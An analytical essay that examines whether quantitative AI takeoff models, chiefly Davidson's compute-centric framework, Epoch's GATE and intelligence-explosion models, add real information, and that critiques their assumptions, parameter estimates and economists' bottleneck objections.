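# Do quantitative AI takeoff models add real information?

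## How Davidson's model works and what he claims for it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Writers define takeoff differently. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. The researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

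The best-known attempt to calculate a takeoff speed is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Davidson measures the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could rearrange their work to do so within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not they actually do. He calls the 20% threshold "fairly arbitrary", but a single success such as driving might bring AI to 5%, and by 50% AI may already have transformed the economy. The 20% threshold represents about $10 trillion of work a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for labour.

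People want this number because it helps show how much time there will be to react. According to the full version of Davidson's study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, a fast takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. It also gives rivals less time to catch up with the leader.

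Nobody has observan AI takeoff, so there is no track record to extrapolate, and Davidson uses a growth model instead. A model like his could add information by deriving consequences that were not obvious from its inputs, by showing which inputs matter most so that people know what to measure, or by making predictions that could turn out to be wrong. If it did none of these, it would only restate his guesses as precise numbers.

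### The distance to cross

At bottom the calculation is distance divided by speed. Davidson measures the distance in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run in the world at a given time:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. "Software" here means how much a FLOP achieves compared with one running 2020 algorithms, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so the speed is easy to calculate from its parts.

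The formula makes the strong assumption that some quantity of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.) Davidson takes this assumption from Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when such AI will arrive, and his central guess for the quantity is 10^36 FLOP. That is about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) more than the largest training run of mid-2022. In the model, better algorithms only lower this requirement. The model leaves out wholly new approaches to AI and sudden jumps in ability. A jump would make takeoff faster, even across a wide gap, and Davidson gives about a 6% chance of a large one near the human range. He also leaves out training data. Takeoff would be slower if good data takes long to gather, and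 faster if it doesn't.

Davidson defines the "effective FLOP gap" as how much more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible.

The evidence for this is weak, as Davidson acknowledges. Some of it comes from language models. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as big as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would make the gap about 5 OOMs. Other evidence comes from brains. In studies of people, a 10% larger brain is associated with 4 or 5 extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", Davidson estimates that a brain ten times as large would gain well over 100 points, which seems enough to cross the gap. That makes the gap 2 OOMs if a model ten times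 as large needs a hundred times as much training compute.

The problem with the brain argument is that it puts intelligence on a single scale. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that calculators can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI might use strengths like this to do 20% of all tasks while remaining very bad at the rest, in which case the gap between 20% and 100% would be wide. The gap would also be wide if the first tasks required training only on ten-second exercises but the last required training on month-long projects. On the other hand, it is hard to automate part of a job. If firms can't make much use of AI until it can do nearly the whole job, the gap would be narrow.

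Davidson gives each consideration a weight from 1 to 5 and arrives at 4 OOMs partly by taking a weighted average. He is open about the procedure, and it is easy to follow, but he is averaging his own readings of loosely related facts. In the simplest version of the model, the length of takeoff is directly proportional to this estimate.

### The speed of crossing it

To model the speed, Davidson treats improvements in chips and algorithms the way growth economists treat ideas. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research drives progress, but new ideas become harder to find. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, also has this feature. In Davidson's model, each time cumulative research effort doubles, the technology's efficiency doubles r times. His central values for r are about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. With r at 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.7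 times as much effort as the one before, so effort must keep growing to sustain the pace of progress.

A forecast of progress therefore needs a forecast of spending. Davidson assumes that governments and investors will "wake up" to what AI is worth once it could automate 6% of tasks. From then on, worldwide spending on chips grows at 22% a year, spending on hardware research at 17% and spending on software research at 25%. To get the 22%, for example, he looked at revenue growth at the chipmaker TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War and how long it takes to build a chip factory, picked a range from each, and averaged the midpoints. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes these estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

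A developer can also scale up quickly, but only to a limit, by using a larger share of the world's existing chips in a single training run. Davidson expects 1 or 2 OOMs of room for this by 2030, and it is the main reason his model can produce takeoffs of under a year. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives two central guesses for how fast the share could rise, 75% a year in one place and 110% in another.

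These rules don't represent companies deciding whether an investment will be profitable. In reply to critics, Davidson called this "a significant weakness" of the report. It could skew the result in either direction. He worries that his rules are too cautious, because a one-off jump in research budgets at the moment of wake-up would shorten takeoff. But if developers have already claimed most of the available chips before takeoff begins, they lose the quickest way to scale up, and takeoff takes longer.

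### What automation adds

Davidson's work centres on the Full Takeoff Model, a computer simulation in which AI gradually takes over the research that so far only people do. The question is how much automating some tasks helps when people still have to do the others.

Economists answer this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. Call the output of each task y. Total output is then

Y = (average of y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

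ρ measures how well more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. It is often expressed as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, the scarcer task limits output. Davidson uses ρ = −0.5, so σ is two thirds.

Start with L workers spread evenly over all tasks, so that total output is L. Now AI takes over a share x of the tasks. The workers crowd into what remains, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − x). If AI only keeps pace with them on its own tasks, then output on every task, and so total output, has risen by a factor of 1/(1 − x). That is the least automation can do. For the most it can do, let AI output grow without limit. Since ρ is negative, a huge y raised to the power ρ shrinks to nothing, and only the human tasks still count:

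Y = ((1 − x) × (L/(1 − x))^ρ)^(1/ρ) = L/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

With ρ = −0.5 the exponent is 3, so automating half of all tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, depending on how many AIs are at work. For 20% of tasks the range is 1.25 to about 2, and for 75% it is 4 to 64. The upper limits come from the bottleneck of tasks that people still have to do, so even a billion AIs doing half the tasks can't raise output more than eightfold.

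The simulation uses three such functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Epoch, the research group that programmed it, sets out the mathematics in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and the share of tasks that AI can now do. In the best-guess scenario, a training run of 10^32 FLOP with 2020 algorithms lets AI do 20% of tasks, and 10^36 FLOP lets it do all of them. The simulation then calculates how much research gets done, how much chips and algorithms improve, and how much the economy grows, all of which makes the next training run bigger. AI never takes over certain other tasks, because they need machinery or, in software research, chips for experiments. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra machinery would raise world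 output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold.

In the simulation, AI takes on tasks as soon as it can do them. Real-world delays in adoption would limit how much early systems help research, so AGI would come later and takeoff would be slower. But if firms adopt weak AI more slowly than strong AI, delays could also compress the visible part of takeoff into fewer years. Davidson doesn't expect long delays in AI research itself, where there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations. The simulation also assumes that workers move to new tasks immediately when AI takes over their old ones. Davidson accepts that delays in this move would slow takeoff, but he thinks the effect would be small because he doesn't expect AI to eliminate a whole job within AI research.

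### From eight years to three

Davidson estimates that, with human effort alone, effective compute in the largest run grows by 0.7 OOMs a year at first, and by 0.4 once the run's share of chips can't rise any further. At an average of about 0.5 OOMs a year, four OOMs take 8 years.

The full simulation, with Davidson's best guess for every input, gives a takeoff of 5 years. The difference between this and the toy calculation's result understates the effect of automation, because the simulation also handles human investment more carefully, which alone lengthens takeoff to about 12 years. Automation then shortens it from 12 years to 5, a speed-up of about 2.5 times. Davidson adds in a footnote that a simple toy model gives strikingly similar results, so the speed-up may not come from the simulation's complexity, though it looks like a result one could not have inferred from the inputs alone.

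The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Davidson and Epoch ran the model 10,000 times, with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges, to get a spread of results. For each input, Davidson chose a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value, and the computer drew from the lower half of that range as often as from the upper half. He also chose the correlations between inputs by hand, so that spending on hardware research tends to grow quickly in runs where spending on software research does. Whenever a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development, the computer redrew every input except the training requirement for AGI. These redraws lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which accounts for part of the fall from 5 years to a median of about 3. The rest comes from the possibility that AI research is easier to automate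 than other work.

| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Rerun with AGI easier to train | 0.5 | 1.7 | 6.1 |
| Davidson's own beliefs | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

The simulated figures exclude every run in which full automation doesn't arrive by 2100, which is more than one in ten runs in the main simulation. AGI is hardest to build in those runs. In this model, takeoff tends to be slower when AGI is harder to build, so the exclusion probably removes some of the slowest takeoffs.

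The rerun lowers the median training requirement for AGI by a factor of 100,000, from 10^36 FLOP to 10^31. This shortens the median takeoff by a little over a year and about halves the 90th percentile, so the estimate of "a few years" is fairly robust to this change. Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a different median, 3.6 years, from its own run.

The bottom row of the table shows the results after Davidson adjusted them by eye to allow for what the simulation leaves out. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff under a year, mostly for a sudden jump in ability, and made takeoff about 30% longer overall to allow for delays. These corrections roughly cancel at the median, but his 10th percentile is less than half the simulated one, and his 90th is more than 50% longer. His estimate of the chance that takeoff lasts only a few months therefore depends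 more on his judgement than on the model. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he calls his probabilities "not robust" and says he will likely come to see them as unreasonable even given what he knew when he wrote them down.

### What survives if the numbers are wrong

That post also lists the conclusions Davidson thinks hold even for readers who reject his framework. One is that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to build. By the time AI can do 20% of tasks, it could add $10 trillion a year to the world economy, while hardware and software research for AI together cost perhaps $120 billion. Investment in that research would rise sharply, and AI would also speed up the work. If ten years of such progress still didn't produce AGI, then AGI must be far harder to build than AI that can do 20% of tasks. Davidson found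 it difficult to get longer takeoffs from the model without assuming that training AGI takes at least 10^38 FLOP.

Part of this is true almost by definition, since "very hard to build" means that even a lot of progress isn't enough. The substantive claim is that progress will be fast. Even at 0.4 OOMs a year, the slow rate from the toy calculation, with no help from AI, progress covers 4 OOMs in ten years. At half that rate it would cover only 2, and a long takeoff would no longer require AGI to be especially hard to build. So the conclusion holds under modest errors in the growth rates but not large ones. Davidson still gives about a 20% chance to a takeoff longer than ten years.

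His claim about timing is more robust. If the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI earlier. This is because AI able to do 20% of tasks then needs less compute, so it appears sooner and starts to speed up research sooner. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that if takeoff is two years shorter, AGI comes three years later. The direction of this tradeoff holds under almost any error in the inputs, because it requires only that partly capable AI speeds up the development of better AI. The size of the tradeoff is much more sensitive to such errors. Davidson notes that others had made the qualitative point before him, so the model mostly adds an estimate of the size.

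Davidson also ranked the inputs by how far the results shifted when he moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value and held the others fixed. The training requirement for AGI had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The next largest effects came from the loss from running research in parallel (doubling the researchers less than doubles the progress), the returns to software research, how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, the strength of the bottleneck, and how far extra thinking time can substitute for training. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one reader of the draft named the gap as the most important parameter.

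This ranking is useful and could hold even if every best guess were somewhat off, but it depends on well-chosen ranges. An input scores high if the results are sensitive to it, but also if Davidson was very unsure of it and gave it a wide range. Changing one input at a time also misses cases where two inputs matter only in combination. Still, the ranking shows that the answer depends most on the two quantities with the poorest evidence, which a reader would not have guessed from the headline figure of three years.

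Testable predictions are harder to find. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that the share of tasks AI could automate can't currently be measured straightforwardly. The simulation does give figures for some measurable things, such as the price of computation. In the median results, FLOP per dollar doubles every 3.1 years a decade before full automation and every 2.7 years five years before it, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data. The doubling time drops sharply only in the last two years, to 1.2 years and then to 0.3. World output would give an earlier signal, since its doubling time falls from 21 years a decade before full automation to 8.4 years five years before it. But Davidson trusts this forecast least, because the model includes no delays to deployment and he thinks its growth rates for the world economy are too high as a result.

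## GATE and the assumptions built into growth models

Epoch's 2025 model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), mainly changes Davidson's spending rules, which he had called a significant weakness. It keeps his assumption that effective compute determines what AI can do, as well as a gap between early and full automation. But in GATE an imagined planner decides each year how much of the world's output to invest in AI, knowing what the investment will bring, whereas spending in Davidson's model follows growth rates picked in advance.

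### From chips to output and back

GATE has three modules. The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The planner can spend it on chips, hardware research or software research. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. The cost of new computing capacity rises steeply with the pace of expansion. About 30% of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and research yields less as chips and algorithms approach assumed limits.

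The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. By default, that share is 10% until effective compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP. Each tenfold increase after that adds about 15% of all tasks, until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5 FLOP. Extra thinking time can partly make up for a smaller training run, with a hundredfold increase counting as a tenfold larger run. The planner uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers". Each worker needs 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest.

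The third module covers the wider economy:

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, T combines the output of all labour tasks, and A is all other technology. T uses the same bottleneck formula as Davidson's model, but with ρ at −0.65 instead of −0.5, so scarce tasks limit output slightly more. Part of the output goes back into chips and research, which raises later output.

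The planner maximises the total value of people's consumption over time, discounting the future at 5% a year and giving less weight to an extra dollar when people are richer. The computer starts with a guess at the whole plan and repeatedly adjusts it to raise that total. In the basic version, the planner knows from the start exactly how much compute full automation will take.

### A fifth of world output

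Investors who know that AI will eventually do all work have good reason to invest in it early. In *GATE*, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level in early 2025, and most of that money is spent before AI brings in much income. During automation, the economy grows by roughly 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3%. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

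With default settings, GATE's planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI itself calls this result unrealistic. Epoch's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion and contrasts it with the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project.

Actual spending is far below the planner's 20% of world output. *GATE* estimates that the major AI companies spent about $200 billion in 2024, or roughly 0.2% of the $110 trillion it uses for world output. Even five times that amount would be less than 1%.

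This gap doesn't by itself refute the model. The planner's choice shows what would be worth doing if the model were right, but nobody is in a position to do it. The economist Ben Golub, in a review published by Epoch AI, points out that sufficiently complete markets would reach the planner's solution, apart from the effects of research that benefits people other than those who pay for it. So the gap could come from those spillovers, from imperfect markets, from investors who doubt that AI will automate everything, or from a model that overstates what AI is worth. Spending figures alone can't distinguish these explanations. Epoch's *AI and explosive growth redux* suggests that the world may be underinvesting by far more than its authors had thought, while its announcement of *GATE* attributes some of the model's unrealistic results to the assumption that AI can replace workers without robots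 or other equipment.

The gap does show that GATE's default dates and growth rates don't describe the real world. Effective compute accumulates, so a planner who spends trillions in the first year automates everything sooner. Users can switch on an option that makes the planner undervalue research, or one that makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall partway. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* finds that over a fifth of output still goes back into AI with the second option on, so that option doesn't solve the problem. The same report lists calibrating the model to real-world data as further work.

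### What the structure decides

Some of GATE's results follow from its structure, whatever numbers the user enters. Its most important structural assumption is that enough compute can automate every task. Tasks that still need people limit output, but that limit disappears once every task is automated. The option for uncertainty keeps this assumption, because the planner may doubt that automation will reach 100%, but in the simulation it always can. If some work will always need a person, GATE's long-run growth rates are much too high.

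GATE also uses a fixed list of tasks. People have often moved into kinds of work that didn't exist before, and some economists expect this to prevent full automation. Leaving out new tasks probably makes the modeled transition too fast.

Two other assumptions have the opposite effect. GATE holds technology outside AI fixed, so A in the equation never rises, however many digital workers there are. AI adds labour but doesn't invent better engines or medicines. *GATE* explains that letting AI speed up research in general would, for many parameter values, send growth to infinity in finite time, and a planner can't easily maximise infinite consumption. In models where growth comes only from accumulating capital and labour, it often levels off after full automation. If growth in GATE levels off too, that is weak evidence about the real world, because the model leaves out the mechanism most likely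 to keep growth from levelling off.

Training compute also loses its value in GATE after full automation, because the share of tasks automated can't go above 100%, so the planner stops paying for larger training runs. The equations leave out AI that does things no human can do. GATE therefore probably underestimates the pace of change after full automation, even if it predicts full automation too early.

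Epoch AI tells GATE's users to treat its output as conditional forecasts, not as Epoch's own predictions, and to rely much more on the qualitative dynamics than on the numbers. It also warns that the solver may fail to find the best plan, and suggests changing a setting slightly to see whether the result jumps. An Epoch researcher, writing in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), describes GATE as having over forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and optional features that can make it especially unstable.

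This advice is sensible, but it leaves fewer informative results than one might hope. The finding that growth accelerates as the last bottlenecks fall is close to a restatement of the bottleneck formula. It is more interesting that investment arrives long before revenue, and this follows from the planner's foresight.

### Two reviews

In a warm review, Golub praises GATE for taking physical limits and human bottlenecks seriously, and says that writing down equations gives people "a starting point to argue about". His main objection is that ρ is fixed. AI that handles routine work may make experienced staff more valuable, and later AI may replace or supervise them, but the same ρ has to describe both periods. He suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions could change if ρ varied over time or between parts of the economy. If so, relying on those predictions is less safe than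 Epoch suggests.

He accepts the planner as a reasonable starting point but finds it limiting for policy questions. He wants the model to include taxes, subsidies and other distortions. For example, companies racing for a monopoly might invest too much. And because they don't bear all the risks AI creates, it isn't obvious that the world does too little AI research.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has nearly the opposite worry. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, written after about three hours with the paper, he objects that GATE's assumptions in effect ignore superhuman performance, such as the possibility that AI might do research faster or better than any person, or change how quickly chip factories are built. He also ran the website's 95th-percentile scenario and found it much less aggressive than his own median takeoff. The disagreement is starker because that scenario sets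 the parameters themselves to 95th-percentile values.

Greenblatt suspected that no choice of settings would reproduce his view, though he wasn't sure. If he is right, this is an objection to the model's equations, and trying more settings wouldn't resolve it.

### How economists judge the machinery

Most economists who work on this expect much less growth than GATE produces. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the difference largely to what economists call "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else.

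Daron Acemoglu's well-known 2024 estimate is among the lowest. He worked out which tasks AI might soon affect and how much it would save on each, and concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade to the growth of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports this figure alongside a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. The sevenfold difference comes from their choice of inputs. Neither figure directly contradicts GATE, because both concern a decade of limited AI, while GATE simulates AI that eventually performs every task.

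The general argument about bottlenecks comes from Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They showed that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas, but that otherwise tasks that are essential and hard to improve could hold it back. This result is conditional and does not forecast whether full automation will happen. The GATE paper accepts the argument but assumes that the condition for fast growth will eventually hold.

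Charles Jones has since tried to put numbers on it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his favourite sort of illustration: a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, and its owner is not 100 million times more productive. With Christopher Tonetti, he asks what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

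(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They use a σ of 0.3, which implies that infinite productivity in all the cognitive work that now makes up a third of GDP would raise GDP by only 18%. This result depends heavily on σ, so it is weaker evidence against the fast-takeoff models than it first appears. The table shows the results of the same formula with the values from GATE and from Davidson's model.

| Value of σ | Infinite automation of one third | Infinite automation of 95% |
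|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 1.2 times the output | 3.6 times |
| 0.61 (*GATE*) | 1.9 times | 100 times |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | 2.25 times | 400 times |

GATE would produce smaller initial gains than its row shows, because it treats capital as a separate input. The formula also leaves displaced workers idle, so every gain in the table is too small if they can move to the remaining tasks. Still, the same equation gives values in the last column that vary by a factor of more than 100.

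GATE's σ, which measures how easily tasks substitute for one another, may be too high. Epoch took it from estimates, between 0.45 and 0.87, of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti point out that the two measures differ when firms can respond by automating more tasks. Automating another task is itself a way to replace labour, so such estimates probably overstate σ.

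Their evidence for weak links is historical. They estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed fixed since 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Better machines help much less when no new tasks are automated. But the estimate depends on asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when each became automated, a measurement the two economists call "heroic". If automation went half as fast as measured, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

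They then run two simulations of the future. If machines improve as fast as they have across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always require a person. Both simulations use the same equations and the same σ. They differ mainly in how much faster machines improve than people, which is 3.6 percentage points a year in the first and 9.5 in the second. So even a model built by economists who stress bottlenecks can produce an explosion. However, the faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2% a year instead of the actual 2%, a flaw much like GATE's.

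*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (William Nordhaus, 2021) proposed tests for telling in advance which path the economy is on. One is whether capital's share of income rises steadily, as it should if machines are replacing labour everywhere. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Jones and Tonetti put the American capital share at 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, which is at most a weak signal. The test could also miss an explosion. In the version of their model where the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the capital share stays near 36%, but growth can still explode. And if machines improve only at the historical rate, the paths with full and incomplete automation look the same for 75 years.

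Modellers usually reply to the bottleneck objection by saying that full automation would remove the bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that automating the last tasks removes the last constraints, so explosive growth is hard to avoid if full automation is possible. Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude from their review of growth theory that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not. These are good arguments, but they assume full automation, which many economists doubt.

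In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) run a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. This happens because progress in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances fast enough.

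That "if" concerns an input. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same kind of objection to Jones. The fastest Jones scenario it discusses has growth of 13% by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, with automation coming earlier than Jones allows. Erdil and Besiroglu count slow automation among the more compelling reasons why explosive growth might not happen. Slow automation would require a large gap in compute and data between AI that begins to speed up the economy and AI that can do everything. The compute gap is essentially Davidson's effective FLOP gap, which none of these growth models can estimate.

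## Two uncertain quantities that decide the answer

Some newer models avoid the effective FLOP gap by starting after it has been crossed. They assume that AI can already do all the work of AI researchers and that the number of chips stays fixed. If AI then improves its own software faster and faster, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Whether this happens in these models depends mainly on the returns to research and on how easily research labour can replace compute.

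### The condition for an explosion

Most of the models start from an equation for the growth of ideas that Charles Jones published in 1995:

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software and Ȧ is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

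Once AI does the research, the amount of labour depends on the software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is a fixed amount of compute. Putting this into the equation gives

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, this rate rises as software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

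Writers use r for two quantities. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Davidson co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, defines r as λ/β, after multiplying λ by labour's weight relative to compute. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. In the equation above, both versions pass 1 when λ passes β, but their values otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05. The estimates of r below are all ratios.

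The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that researchers become more productive when more of them work at once, which contradicts the usual reason for including λ. With the same r and Forethought's λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

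### Forethought's 60%

Forethought's model begins when a developer replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems that are just as capable and think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. The model assumes that this immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The evidence for this is mostly opinion. A survey of five AI researchers implies a factor of about 10 based on their estimates of the total effect, or 28 based on their combined estimates for each source of speed-up. A simple growth formula gives 15. Forethought chose a lower median because weaker AI systems may have found the easiest improvements by then.

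After this jump, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and reports about a 60% chance of acceleration. The model draws r evenly on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of the range on that scale lies above 1, so the 60% comes from Forethought's view of r and is not a finding of the simulation.

The simulation does add information about how far the acceleration goes. Forethought assumes that software can improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the recent pace before it reaches its limits, and that r falls steadily as it approaches them. It estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years' worth of progress happens within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth does. These results depend on the distance to the limits as well as on r, and Forethought calls that distance a "massive remaining uncertainty".

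Forethought gets its median of 1.2 for r by adjusting Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubles this to 2.8 because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, then raises it to 4 to account for methods that improve a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get larger hardware, which would give them new easy improvements to find, and to 1.2 because ideas will probably be harder to find by 2030.

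Each step has a sensible reason, but the result is so close to 1 that leaving out either upward step would change the conclusion. r would end at about 0.6 without the doubling for capability, or about 0.8 without the adjustment for fine-tuning and similar methods.

### The data behind r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records and measures research effort by the number of tests the developers ran. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value above 1.

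Epoch AI's median estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical software. For each estimate, Epoch compared a single average rate of progress with the number of people publishing papers in the field, so it trusts the chess result more. But a chess engine is not much like a language model, so the better data comes from a less relevant field.

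Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three fields of AI research. Their central values, which Chan and colleagues cite, range from 1.2 to 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models is entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

Two other recent papers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both triple every year, so r equals 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gets 1.07 by comparing how fast AI becomes more efficient with how fast AI companies add staff.

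| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Growth of efficiency and research inputs | 1 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Growth of efficiency and staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Forethought | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
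| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Tadepalli's model also drops the assumption that AI can already do all research. It separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can handle, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can handle at all. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. At the central estimates, capability improves comfortably faster than required, while efficiency barely improves fast enough. The simulation produces an explosion in 49% of draws. Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability, because the input ranges merely span the published evidence. More usefully, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

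Estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. One reason is that compute grew throughout the period the data cover, and some software improvements only help at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps a lot in large training runs and relatively little in small ones. One estimate that Tadepalli uses puts the gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 6,930, but changes that depend on scale account for a factor of 2,700. The rest amounts to an improvement of only about 9% a year. At that rate, r would be about 0.1 and there would be no explosion.

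This worries me less as a final answer than as a sign of how little the historical figures settle.

 

The estimates may also be too low. Chan and colleagues point out that most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training. The estimates also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one.

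### How far labour can replace compute

So far the equation has treated labour as the only input to research. But AI researchers also need compute to run their experiments, and in this scenario the amount of compute is fixed. With equal weights on the two inputs, the bottleneck formula from Davidson's 2023 model gives

research speed = (0.5 × C^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Compute and labour are set to 1 today, so research speed is also 1. A negative ρ caps research speed at 0.5^(1/ρ) however much labour grows, as with the automated tasks in Davidson's model. The table shows this cap and the speed after a 900-fold increase in labour, like the one in Forethought's model. It ignores losses from researchers getting in each other's way.

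| ρ | σ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | no limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
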